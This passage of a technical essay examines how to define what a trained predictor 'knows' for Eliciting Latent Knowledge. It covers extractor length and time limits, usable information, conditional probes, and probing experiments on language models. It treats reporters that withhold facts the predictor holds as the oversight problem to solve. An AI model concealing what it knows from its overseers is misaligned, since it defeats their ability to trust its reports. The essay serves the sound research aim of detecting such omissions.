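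As Aaronson points out, computer scientists faced a similar difficulty when they defined the hardest problems in a class. They call a problem complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program that can look up its answers could efficiently solve every other problem in the class. This definition works well for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. It fails for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, if the program that looks up the answers may also take polynomial time. Such a program can ignore those answers and solve the other problem unaided, so every problem in P would count as one of the hardest. The usual remedy is to allow the program very little working memory, on the order of 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Most computer scientists believe that a program this limited can't solve every problem in P by itself, though nobody has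 proved it.

Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if a program too weak to do either one can translate between them. We could likewise require an extractor to be too weak to do the predictor's work. If an extractor can look up an entry in a trace but can't test whether a number is prime, and it still correctly reports which numbers are prime, then the predictor must have done the testing. The limit would have to depend on the question, since an extractor far too weak to infer a theft from a video may still be able to do long division. Limiting computing power also doesn't exclude lookup programs, because comparing two fingerprints takes almost no computation.

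### Requiring many answers and charging for storage

One way to exclude lookup programs is to require an extractor to answer in a stated share of situations, such as one per cent. A lookup program would then have to store about 10<sup>16</sup> fingerprints. But some questions arise only rarely, such as whether the thief is left-handed, which applies only on nights when there is a thief. If we measure the share over those nights alone, and there are a thousand of them, a lookup program can store an answer for each in about 81,000 bits, not much more than the extractor with 4,096 weights needs.

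A program can also meet the requirement by answering easy questions correctly. It answers "in the room" on nights when nobody opens the vault, and gives its stored answer on the one disputed night. If the rule for quiet nights takes 100 bits, the total rises only from 420 to about 520 bits. To exclude this program, we would have to require correct answers in some share of the situations that resemble the disputed one, and someone would have to decide which situations those are.

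Penalising stored answers works better if we weigh the penalty against how much the program helps over many nights. The minimum description length principle does this. Under it, we choose the model that minimises the sum of the model's length and the length of the data when encoded with the model's help. Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. Among programs that finish in time, they pick the one that minimises program length plus the average number of bits still needed to specify the correct answers.

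A stored answer is not worth its length by this standard, because it takes 81 bits and saves only as many bits as the answer was surprising. If the diamond disappears on one night in a million, knowing that it disappeared saves about 20 bits. An extractor that takes 150 bits and reliably detects thefts saves more than its length after eight of them, about 160 bits.

L-knowledge uses Levin complexity, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. Finzi and colleagues describe a case that such measures don't capture. Any single string from a pseudorandom generator has low Levin complexity, because a short, fast program containing the secret key can print it. Finzi and colleagues instead choose one program for all the strings before anyone picks a key. They prove that if this program must run in polynomial time, nearly every bit of the string remains unpredictable to it.

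In Demski's definition, we choose the extractor after we know the situation, so it may contain a key that isn't in the trace. Suppose the message on the vault's camera is encrypted with a 128-bit key. An extractor could contain the key, decrypt whatever it finds and abstain if the result is unreadable. Its total might be 150 + 128 + 20 = 298. If L is 420, the predictor counts as knowing what the message says.

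A limit on length also makes an extractor easier to test. Aaronson describes a theorem from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning that relates the number of possible hypotheses to the number of random examples needed to trust one of them. If the limit leaves fewer than 2<sup>420</sup> possible programs, about 30,000 examples are enough. When one of these programs gives the right answer on that many randomly chosen nights, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that it is right on at least 99 per cent of all such nights. A program that short has no room to store 30,000 answers, so it must rely on a pattern. In ELK, though, people can check the answers only on nights they understand, and those nights don't include the undetectable thefts.

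### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that also fixes the extractor before the situation. It measures how much one quantity, X, helps a limited observer predict another, Y. The definition starts with a set V of models the observer may use, such as all linear formulas or all programs that finish within some time limit. Each model takes either X or nothing and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. For example, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, and 3 bits if it was one eighth.

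Let H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) be the lowest average loss that any one model in V can achieve when it sees X, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y|∅) the lowest it can achieve when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y|∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be able to ignore X. If a model in V returns a probability distribution for some value of X, V must also contain a model that returns that distribution for every value of X. Seeing X then can't worsen the best achievable loss, so usable information is never negative.

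Suppose a message is about one of four equally likely topics. An observer who hasn't seen it has a log loss of 2 bits when predicting the topic. A model that can read the plain text identifies the topic and has a loss of zero, so the plain text contains 2 bits of usable information about the topic. If the message is encrypted and the models have no key and little time, they can hardly do better than guess, so the usable information is close to zero. An observer with unlimited computing power could get 2 bits from either version.

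Claude Shannon's standard measure of information assumes that unlimited observer. By his measure, no amount of processing can increase the information that data contain about something else. Processing can increase usable information, however. Decrypting the message, for example, raises it from almost nothing to 2 bits. Usable information is therefore well suited to predictors. Everything a fixed predictor computes is a function of its input, so in Shannon's sense its internal numbers contain no more information about the diamond than the video did, but they may make that information much easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may also contain a lot of information about a fact in such a nonlinear form that a limited model can use little of it.

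Constant programs get no credit under this definition, because H<sub>V</sub>(Y|∅) already includes the best constant guess. Lookup programs get almost none, because the average covers all 2<sup>60</sup> situations and a lookup program helps in only one. But averaging also gives low scores to knowledge of rare facts. If the diamond is missing on one night in a thousand, the best constant guess has an average loss of only about 0.011 bits per night, so even a perfect extractor can't improve on it by more than that.

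*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which compares the two losses on a single occasion. For a perfect extractor, the difference is about 10 bits on the night of the theft and about 0.0014 bits on an ordinary night. It can be negative if the model would have done better to ignore its input on that occasion.

An extractor that tests a number for primality itself still gets full credit if V contains programs that can run the test. To withhold that credit, we need to compare the extractor with one that doesn't use the predictor.

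### What the predictor adds to its input

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed such a comparison for language models in *Conditional probing*. They used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's internal numbers. The property might be a word's part of speech, such as whether "record" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The usual method was to train one probe on the internal numbers and another on a baseline, such as the word's identity, then subtract the second probe's score from the first's.

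Subtraction is misleading when the network represents only what the baseline lacks. Suppose its internal numbers distinguish nouns from verbs for ambiguous words like "record", but contain nothing about other words. Most words are unambiguous, so the baseline scores higher and subtraction gives a negative result, even though the network has computed something the baseline can't provide. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes and the internal numbers to only one, so the difference between their scores reflects only what those numbers add.

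The two methods gave different results for ELMo, an early language model. With simple subtraction, usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. When both probes had the baseline, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the apparent loss was information the word itself already provided.

For the vault, the baseline would be the camera's input together with the proposed actions. A primality test works just as well on the input as on the whole trace, so the predictor gets no credit for a number it only copied. If the predictor tested the number and left the result in its trace, it gets credit relative to any family of extractors too slow to run the test. The predictor gets no credit for what a lookup program extracts, because the program can identify the night from a fingerprint of the input as well as from a fingerprint of the trace.

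We can make the same comparison in Demski's units. Suppose an extractor needs at least 160 units if it reads the whole trace, and at least 5,000 if it reads only the input. The predictor then saves the extractor 4,840 units. This saving can't be much greater than the number of units needed to write down and run the predictor, because an extractor with only the input could contain a copy of the predictor.

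The comparison gives the predictor no credit for anything obvious in its input, such as whether the vault's lights are on. This is a drawback in a definition of knowledge, because someone who reads a number off a card knows the number, even if anyone else could have read it. The comparison measures only what the predictor has contributed. For ELK, that may be the more important part of its knowledge, since people need less help with facts they can easily get from the video. In practice, we also can't be sure we have found the best extractor for the input alone. If we compare with a poor one, we will give the predictor credit for work it didn't do.

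Extractors of this kind already cause problems in research on language models. Several methods use one language model to describe in words the activations (internal numbers) of another. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared the results with those of a model that received the original text and the question but no activations.

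| Average share of correct answers | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned to read activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Model given activations without fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Model given only the text and question | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than the model without activations, so we can't tell from these questions whether the descriptions reveal anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues then set up a test in which the describing model knew facts that the other model didn't, and found that the describing model often answered from its own knowledge.

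Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about things the describing model couldn't have learned elsewhere. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses tests whose answers are absent from the input text. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested describing models on a secret word that another model had learned in training but never included in its outputs. All four describing models were more accurate when they scored each word on a list of candidates than when they wrote an answer freely. But the list narrows the possible answers, so if it has 16 equally likely words, the activations need to supply only 4 bits.

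### Demski's case for counting too much

Demski thinks his definition can allow some programs that supply their own answers. He argues that, as with probabilistic knowledge, extra true answers are harmless as long as L-knowledge covers everything the predictor knows.

This is a good reply for primality tests. Someone can write the test and run it, and people are no worse off for learning that the number is prime. The reply is less convincing for lookup programs, because a reporter can't state the correct program's output without knowing whether that program is the one that stores "gone" or the one that stores "in the room". If L is above 420 in the example, a reporter that states everything the predictor L-knows would have to be right about the guard's breakfast with no evidence. Nobody can build such a reporter, so Demski's argument would guarantee nothing about the reporters people can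 build. For safety, too, L has to be low enough to exclude stored answers.

Overcounting is the more serious error for an account of knowledge. With L above 420, a trained predictor and an untrained network with random weights would both know everything, provided that their traces differ from one situation to the next. We could then no longer use "knowledge" to describe what training achieved. We also couldn't use it to judge a reporter, because omitting the guard's breakfast would count as withholding knowledge just as much as omitting the photograph in front of the camera.

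## What closeness could measure

Demski's criterion needs a measure of how far a predictor is from a variant that can report a fact. One candidate is the length of the added program plus the log of its running time. Others are the program's length alone, its running time alone, the size of the change to the predictor, and the work needed to find that change. These measures often disagree, and each gives an odd result in some simple case.

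### Length or time alone

An extractor's length measures how much information it contains itself. A limit of a few hundred bits excludes a program that contains its own model of thieves and cameras. But it allows a program that tries every 128-bit key, so under a length limit alone, the owner of the encrypted book would count as knowing how to write SuperSort.

A length limit can also count against a predictor merely because its concepts differ from ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that reasons in terms of low-level physics, and a translator that uses it to answer how many people are in a room. The translator may need increasingly complex functions as we add layers between the human picture and the predictor's, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields. They admit that the example isn't very realistic and that the complexity couldn't grow forever, since the physical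 world is finitely complex, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect. If two predictors keep track of the people equally well, a length limit might lead us to credit only the one with more familiar concepts.

Christiano and colleagues penalized length to choose between reporters, so they only had to compare the reporters' lengths. A definition of knowledge has to set a limit on length, so the honest translator's length matters even if every dishonest one is longer. Christiano and colleagues also considered training a separate reporter for each narrow question, since a translator for one question needs only a few concepts.

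Running time measures whether the answer arrives soon enough to be useful. A time limit excludes the key search and the simulation that runs for 10<sup>30</sup> steps. But under a time limit alone, an extractor could look up its answer in an impossibly large table of traces, and the predictor would count as knowing everything.

### Levin's sum

Leonid Levin came up with the idea of adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. His *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) defines the complexity Kt of an object as the lowest such sum among all programs that output it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) presents Kt as a fix for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object, however slow. No method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, because we can't always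 tell whether a short program that is still running will ever finish. Kt avoids this problem because a program that has run for enough steps can no longer have the lowest sum.

The logarithm comes from a method of search. Hutter starts with two algorithms for the same problem, when we don't know which is faster. Running both at half speed until one finds the answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's method runs every program at once and gives a program of K bits a 2<sup>−K</sup> share of the time. If that program needs T steps, it finishes once the whole search has run for 2<sup>K</sup> × T steps. For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps gets 1/1,024 of the time, so it finishes after about a million steps of searching.

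Demski's sum, K + log<sub>2</sub> T, is the base-2 logarithm of 2<sup>K</sup> × T, the time a blind search would take to reach the extractor and run it. One more bit of length adds as much to the sum as one doubling of running time, because each doubles the search time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the same ordering of programs in terms of probability. If we wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular K-bit program would come up with probability 2<sup>−K</sup>, and Levin's search favours programs with a high ratio of probability to running time.

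This justification only partly applies to a predictor. Levin's search must check every output and discard the wrong ones, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that the search is effective only when the check is fast. The vault's owners have no such check for thefts they can't detect.

Demski's sum is also a poor guide to how hard it would be to find an extractor in practice, because programmers and training methods don't search blindly. The extractor that reads one entry of the trace had a sum of about 160, so a blind search for it would take about 2<sup>160</sup> steps. A million machines, each performing a billion billion steps a second, could perform about 2<sup>105</sup> in a year. Yet a programmer who knew where to look could write that extractor in minutes. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts their weights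 a little at a time to reduce errors, and it routinely finds networks that take billions of bits to write down.

Applying Levin's measure directly to the answer would count every fact as known. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) uses a version, Kt(w|u), that measures how hard it is to produce w when u is available. Here u would be the trace and w the answer about the diamond. Kt(w|u) is never much more than the length of w, because a program can simply contain w. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, so its Kt would always be low. Demski avoids this by applying the sum to an extractor that has to be right whenever it answers.

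### A billion-bit translator

A search that would outlast the universe can add only 128 to the sum, the same as storing a 128-bit key. The arithmetic here is not Demski's. As we saw, an extractor with the key stored in it might have a total of 150 + 128 + 20 = 298. If we remove the key and have the program try all 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities, K falls to about 150 and log<sub>2</sub> T rises to 148, so the total is again 298.

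The vault extractor that combines 4,096 weighted numbers needs more than 65,000 bits. If we set L high enough to allow it, the predictor also counts as knowing the contents of any readable message encrypted with a 128-bit key. The criterion then treats the encrypted book and the readable one the same, although Demski introduced it to distinguish them.

A realistic translator could be much longer. Suppose it is a neural network with 62.5 million weights of 16 bits each, which is small compared with current language models. Writing it down takes a billion bits, so L must exceed a billion. A program of 1,000 bits could then run for about 2<sup>999,999,000</sup> steps. That number has about 301 million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Factoring a 2,048-bit number or simulating 10<sup>30</sup> steps would hardly affect the total. The predictor would count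 as knowing nearly everything anyone could compute from its trace, so we would be close to logical omniscience again.

Giving length less weight doesn't solve the problem. If we replaced K with its square root, a billion bits would count as about 31,600, so a short program could still run for roughly 2<sup>31,600</sup> steps.

### Separate limits

A better repair is to limit length and time separately. Complexity theorists already use such a measure, K<sup>t</sup>, alongside Levin's. With K<sup>t</sup>, we fix a time limit t in advance and find how short a program can be if it must finish within t steps (*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, 2026).

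For the vault, we might allow 1.1 billion bits and 2<sup>60</sup> steps. A thousand machines, each performing a billion steps a second, could finish in about 13 days. The table uses rough figures to compare these two limits with a single limit of 1.1 billion on the sum.

| What the extractor does | K | log<sub>2</sub> T | Allowed by the sum? | Allowed by separate limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one entry of the trace | 150 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
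| Translates with 62.5 million weights | 1 billion | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Tries every 128-bit key | 150 | 148 | Yes | No |
| Runs a simulation for 10<sup>30</sup> steps of about 1,000 operations each (10<sup>33</sup> in total) | 150 | 110 | Yes | No |
| Decrypts with a key stored in its code | 278 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises one night and gives a stored answer | 380 | 40 | Yes | Yes |

Separate limits rule out the key search and the long simulation but allow the translator. They also allow stored keys and answers, which are short and quick to use. A program of 1.1 billion bits can hold more than 13 million fingerprints with their answers. We would still have to require that an extractor save more than its own length over many nights, or do better than any extractor that sees only the camera's input.

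A fixed time limit also doesn't account for the predictor's size. If a trace had 2<sup>70</sup> entries, an extractor limited to 2<sup>60</sup> steps couldn't read most of it. We could instead set the limit relative to the predictor's own running time. Cryptographers have done something similar with proofs of knowledge. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) proposes a definition guaranteeing that the time a prover spends on the proof is comparable to the time it spends extracting the knowledge.

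We then have to decide whether to use the predictor's actual running time on a given run or its longest possible running time. The same choice arises with zero-knowledge protocols, in which the verifier should learn nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Cryptographers show this by simulating, without the prover's help, everything the verifier sees. In *Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge*, Pandey, Pass and colleagues build protocols for which the simulation takes about as long as the verifier actually took, rather than the longest it could have taken. Suppose the vault's predictor takes 2<sup>30</sup> steps on a quiet night and 2<sup>45</sup> on its busiest. If we base the extractor's limit on the busiest night, the extractor may do about 33,000 times as much work on the quiet night as the predictor did.

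A relative limit has the advantage that a faster computer speeds up the predictor and the extractor alike. Its drawback is that a predictor can count as knowing more just because it wastes steps. Suppose the predictor uses 2<sup>50</sup> steps, the extractor may use the same number, and each decryption takes 2<sup>20</sup>. The extractor can try 2<sup>30</sup> keys, so the predictor counts as knowing any message encrypted with a 30-bit key. If an engineer adds a pointless loop that makes the predictor a million times slower, it also counts as knowing messages encrypted with 50-bit keys. Conversely, making the predictor more efficient would reduce what it counts as knowing. We could reduce both effects by giving every extractor a modest minimum number of steps and an absolute maximum, with the relative limit applying in between.

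The limit on an extractor's length could also be relative to the length of the predictor. In their exchange with Demski, the ARC side suggested that an honest reporter might grow more complex without limit as predictors grow, but always have, for example, 0.1 per cent of the predictor's complexity. If length scales the same way, a billion-bit reporter would be within the limit for a trillion-bit predictor. The limit has to stay well below the predictor's own length, because an extractor that long could contain a rival predictor.

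### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language we write it in. Hutter explains that changing the language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. This is because we can translate any program by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. Running time is also fairly stable. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), a well-chosen universal machine can simulate any other in at most a constant times t log t steps, where t is the original running time. For a program that runs for 2<sup>60</sup> steps, the log t factor adds only about 6 to the base-2 logarithm of the running time.

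Theorists can usually ignore the constant because they study objects of unlimited length, but it matters when we ask about one predictor with one value of L. In the vault example, the total was 160 for reading the answer from a single entry and 210 for working it out from the coordinates of the diamond and the walls. A language designed for geometry might have short instructions for comparing positions but need clumsy code to read other kinds of entry, which could change the totals to 220 and 190. With L at 200, someone using the first language would say that the predictor knows the answer when it is in the entry but not when only the coordinates are available, and someone using the second would say the opposite.

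An interpreter might take 10,000 bits, which is far more than the gap between 160 and 210 but only 0.001% of a billion. We therefore shouldn't read much into a difference of a few hundred bits unless it appears in several ordinary languages. We should also choose the language before seeing the predictor, because a language could have a single instruction that runs the entire translator. The theorem about constants would still hold for this language, but the constant would be about a billion bits.

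### The size of the change

Demski's informal statement is about a close version of the system itself, so we might measure closeness by how much of the predictor we have to change. This measure penalizes an extractor that uses its own model of the world instead of the predictor, since adding that model would be a large change.

Closeness is better measured by the number of bits needed to describe the change than by the number of weights altered. In many networks, we can double all the weights leading into a unit and halve all those leading out of it without affecting any forecast. Doing this throughout the network would change a huge number of weights, but one short instruction describes the whole change. Hutter describes a related measure of similarity, due to Paul Vitányi and others, based on the length of the shortest program for computing one object from another. Researchers approximate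 it with ordinary file compressors and have used it to reconstruct family trees of languages, though Hutter notes that the accuracy of such approximations is hard to assess.

Vitányi's measure is symmetric, but for knowledge the direction matters. Deleting a system's ability to answer questions takes only a short instruction, while adding that ability may take a billion bits. We should therefore count only the bits needed to turn the predictor into the reporting variant.

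A small change to a system can still greatly alter what it does. Suppose the predictor contains a routine that looks for patterns in the video by trial and error and stops after a second. By changing one number, we could let the routine run until it found the key to an encrypted message. This variant would differ from the predictor by a few bits, but we would hardly say the predictor had known the message. A limit on the size of the change therefore has to come with a limit on running time.

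Small changes to a predictor also add up. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* shows that Levin's measure of how hard it is to produce one object from another is at most the total for going through a third object, plus a small logarithmic term, which is needed because the combined program has to mark where its first part ends. If one variant is 100 units from the predictor and a second variant is 100 units from the first, the second is at most a little over 200 units from the predictor. By repeating such steps, we could eventually get from any predictor to any other program, so we have to measure the whole distance from the original.

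### The cost of finding it

Demski writes that when L-knowledge is absent, the reporting variant either takes too much computation to run or is too hard to find. Running time measures the first difficulty. Program length was meant to measure the second, but a short, fast program can still be impossible to find.

Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, discusses an example from cryptography. A hash function turns strings of any length into strings of a fixed length (160 bits for SHA-1). A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, so there must be a short, fast program that just prints one. But when Rogaway was writing, nobody could write that program for SHA-1, because nobody knew a collision. Researchers published a collision in 2017.

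In a similar case for the vault, the camera sees a new message every night, always encrypted with the same public key. The public key determines the secret key, so there is a short, fast extractor that contains the secret key and decrypts every message. It works on thousands of nights and saves far more than its own length, so it passes the tests that exclude stored answers. But if nobody has the secret key, no known search could find the extractor in a realistic time, so it would be strange to say that the predictor knows the contents of the messages.

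We could count only extractors that a given search procedure would find with a given number of examples and amount of computing. This excludes the secret key but gives the wrong result in another case. Suppose the designers built a predictor that answers questions truthfully whenever its input begins with a certain 128-bit password. They stored the password in a scrambled form that nobody can reverse, then lost their only unscrambled copy. A variant that supplied the password would be short and fast, but nobody could find it. It seems natural to say that the predictor knows the answers but people can't get them out.

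The secret key can decrypt the messages from the camera's picture alone, but the password only works with the predictor. If we compare the extractor with the best one that sees only the input, the predictor therefore counts as knowing the answers behind the password but not the messages. This means the definition of what a predictor knows can leave out how hard it is to find an extractor. That difficulty still matters when we ask what people could realistically get a reporter to tell them.

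Rogaway distinguishes several ways of stating that a protocol is secure, which correspond to different readings of "could report". In the usual kind of theorem, if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then so does an effective program for finding collisions. For a fixed hash function this is trivially true, because such a program always exists. Rogaway prefers theorems that contain an explicit construction, so that anyone who knows how to attack the protocol also knows how to find collisions. A stronger version requires only that someone possess the means of attack, such as a sealed device whose workings they don't understand.

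Saying that a predictor could report a fact may mean that a suitable variant exists, or that someone could actually produce that variant. Limits on length and time support the first reading, and a limit on how hard the variant is to find supports the second. A trained reporter that works without anyone understanding how would be like Rogaway's sealed device.

Rogaway thinks that no meaningful theory can rest on what people happen to know at the moment, and that explicit constructions make such a theory unnecessary. Researchers could try the same approach with ELK by looking for a procedure that turns any extractor someone finds into a better reporter, rather than proving that no extractor could ever reveal an omission by the reporter. Such a procedure would guarantee less than a proof, since the reporter might leave out things that nobody had found a way to extract. But it would not require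 a claim about every program that might exist.

### How often an extractor may be wrong

An extractor that is right 95 per cent of the time does not count towards L-knowledge. This is a strict standard, since few methods of reading a trained network are likely to be perfect. Allowing an extractor to abstain can help if its mistakes come mainly on dark or crowded nights, because it can abstain on those nights and be right on the rest. It doesn't help if the mistakes look just like the correct answers.

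To allow for some error, we need an accuracy threshold, p, and a probability distribution over situations, D. We could then say that the predictor knows X in the present situation if some extractor within the limits gives an answer there and, under D, its answers are right with probability at least p both when X is true and when X is false. Like Roush's pair of thresholds, this excludes a program that always answers "in the room". The extractor would also have to answer in a reasonable share of both kinds of situation, so that it couldn't qualify by recognising a few nights.

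The same extractor can look reliable or unreliable depending on D. Suppose it is right on 95 per cent of nights with a theft and 95 per cent of nights without one, and that thefts happen on one night in a thousand. In 100,000 nights there will be 100 thefts, and the extractor will detect 95 of them. It will also report a theft on 4,995 of the other 99,900 nights, so only about 2 per cent of its theft reports will be correct. If researchers test it on a set in which half the nights have thefts, 95 per cent of those reports will be correct. Under the proposed definition, the result is the same for both sets, because accuracy is measured separately on nights with and without a theft. Under a definition based on the share of correct reports, the predictor would count as knowing about thefts in the test set but not in ordinary use.

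The SmartVault poses a further difficulty because its search procedure affects which situations arise. Suppose the search considers a million action sequences that would lose the diamond, and the extractor detects 99.99 per cent of them. If the 100 it misses also produce the most attractive videos, the search may pick one of them every time. The extractor's accuracy over all the sequences would then be almost no guide to its accuracy on the one the vault carries out. This is a reason to keep Demski's rule against errors when the extractor will help to choose the actions. For ordinary purposes, such as asking what a weather model knows about tomorrow's wind, a threshold below 100 per cent is much closer to how we speak of knowledge.

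### Whether one threshold is needed

With separate limits on length and time, a graded account of knowledge can give the length of the shortest extractor for each time limit instead of a single difficulty score. An encrypted message without its key might need an extractor of 278 bits if it can run for only 2<sup>20</sup> steps, and 150 bits if it can run for 2<sup>148</sup>. A fact stored in a single entry needs about 150 bits even with very little time. Researchers could use these lengths to compare two predictors, or to see whether a fact becomes easier to extract as training continues, though in practice they could find only upper bounds.

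We still need a threshold to judge a reporter, and we could choose one to suit the purpose. A guard who has to stop a theft needs the answer within seconds and may accept many false alarms. An investigator working out what happened can let an extractor run for a week, but needs to be more certain before accusing anyone. It seems reasonable to say that the predictor knew about the theft by the investigator's standard but not by the guard's. Soysal's time limit is flexible in the same way.

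The danger is that people may choose the purpose after the test. If a reporter omits the photograph in front of the camera and an extractor then finds it in ten minutes, the reporter's developers could reply that they had intended a nine-minute limit. A proof that a reporter omits nothing also needs definite limits, because without them the claim is undefined. Purpose can still determine the limits, but whoever makes the claim should state them before the test, along with the programming language, the required accuracy and the distribution of situations.

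## Close variants of trained language models

Researchers already build close variants of language models and test what those variants can report. A language model is a predictor whose observations are text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large collection of documents (pre-training). Researchers can then change the prompt (the text the model continues), train the model a little further (fine-tuning), or attach a small program that reads its internal numbers. We can measure the size of each change in words, training examples, bits or parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

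### Capability in the Codex paper

OpenAI used a criterion much like Demski's a year before he proposed his. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. An appendix defines a model as "capable" of a task if it has the capacity, even a latent one, to perform it. It is enough that someone can get the model to perform the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than pre-training used, or by "model surgery", directly altering its internals. It is also enough that the model can do another task known to require this one.

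Researchers testing Codex wanted to distinguish a model that can't write good code from one that can but doesn't. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it was capable of writing better code than it did after buggy ones. Their argument also required Codex to be capable of recognising when a user wants correct code. They assumed, without testing it, that fine-tuning would easily bring out this ability.

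The definition requires the technique to use "capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This is circular, because the definition was supposed to establish which capabilities are latent. The comparison with pre-training data doesn't remove the circularity. A 200,000-word textbook is only one five-millionth of a trillion words, so a model fine-tuned on one it had never seen would count as having already been capable of the material. Christiano's condition that a procedure must not do the "hard work" has the same problem. Later researchers have tried to solve it by measuring how much a change adds.

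### Reading facts with a probe

Probes, like those Hewitt and colleagues used, are small classifiers that read a network's internal states without changing the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a state by its own weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Each layer of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, produces 4,096 numbers per word, so a linear probe for one layer needs as many weights as the vault extractor that combined 4,096 numbers. The probe is roughly one two-millionth the length of the model.

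Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to find facts that don't appear in models' answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. An external ranking uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal ranking may use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

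They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark the answers. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

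| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

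The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40 per cent higher than the best external method, but the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

A program that ranks answers correctly may still fail to report the right one. In the Volvo example, the probe gives every answer a probability below one half, so a program that accepted only answers scoring above one half would reject them all. A program that samples 1,000 answers and reports the one with the highest probe score was right on 23.7 per cent of questions, compared with 21.2 per cent for the model's ordinary answer. The figure rose to 32.0 per cent when Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer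 to the candidates, but that method requires someone who already knows the fact.

In principle, a program could supply the answer by trying every name on a list. For a question about a marriage, the list might have to cover all 8.2 billion people alive, which would add about 33 to the base-2 logarithm of the running time. A list that long would also be a much harder test of the probe. If only one wrong name in a million scored higher than the right one, about 8,200 people would rank above the spouse. For many of these facts, the experiment therefore shows only that a small variant of the model can recognise the answer when someone offers it, which is less than Demski's criterion requires.

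### Whether the probe did the work

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any set of labels on a few thousand examples, so good results on those examples mean very little. One standard control gives each word a label by coin toss, keeps that label wherever the word recurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as the real ones, its success may reflect its own capacity to memorise. Another control trains the probe on the states of an untrained network with random weights.

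Facts about marriages and authors are easier to control for than parts of speech, because knowing about other couples hardly helps anyone guess who married whom. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions whose answers are hard to guess and tested the probe on questions that were not in its training set. They also removed a less obvious leak, in which a training question about who Anna is married to, with the answer Ben, gives away the answer to a test question about who Ben is married to.

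The probe was trained mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, so that the labels would match information the model had. Ranking answers to the same question also helps, because a probe that detects only the model's uncertainty can separate easy questions from hard ones but can't use that to rank Volvo Buses above BMW.

Marking errors affect the share of questions with a perfect ranking, 9 per cent, much more than the average over all pairs, because one wrongly marked answer can create or destroy a perfect score. In the researchers' own check, about 9 per cent of the answers that the marking model accepted on manufacturer questions were wrong, but none were wrong on record label questions. The experiment required too much computation to run on larger models, and the gap varied fourfold among three models of similar size, so we can't infer how large the gap is in a current frontier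 model.

### How few parameters are enough

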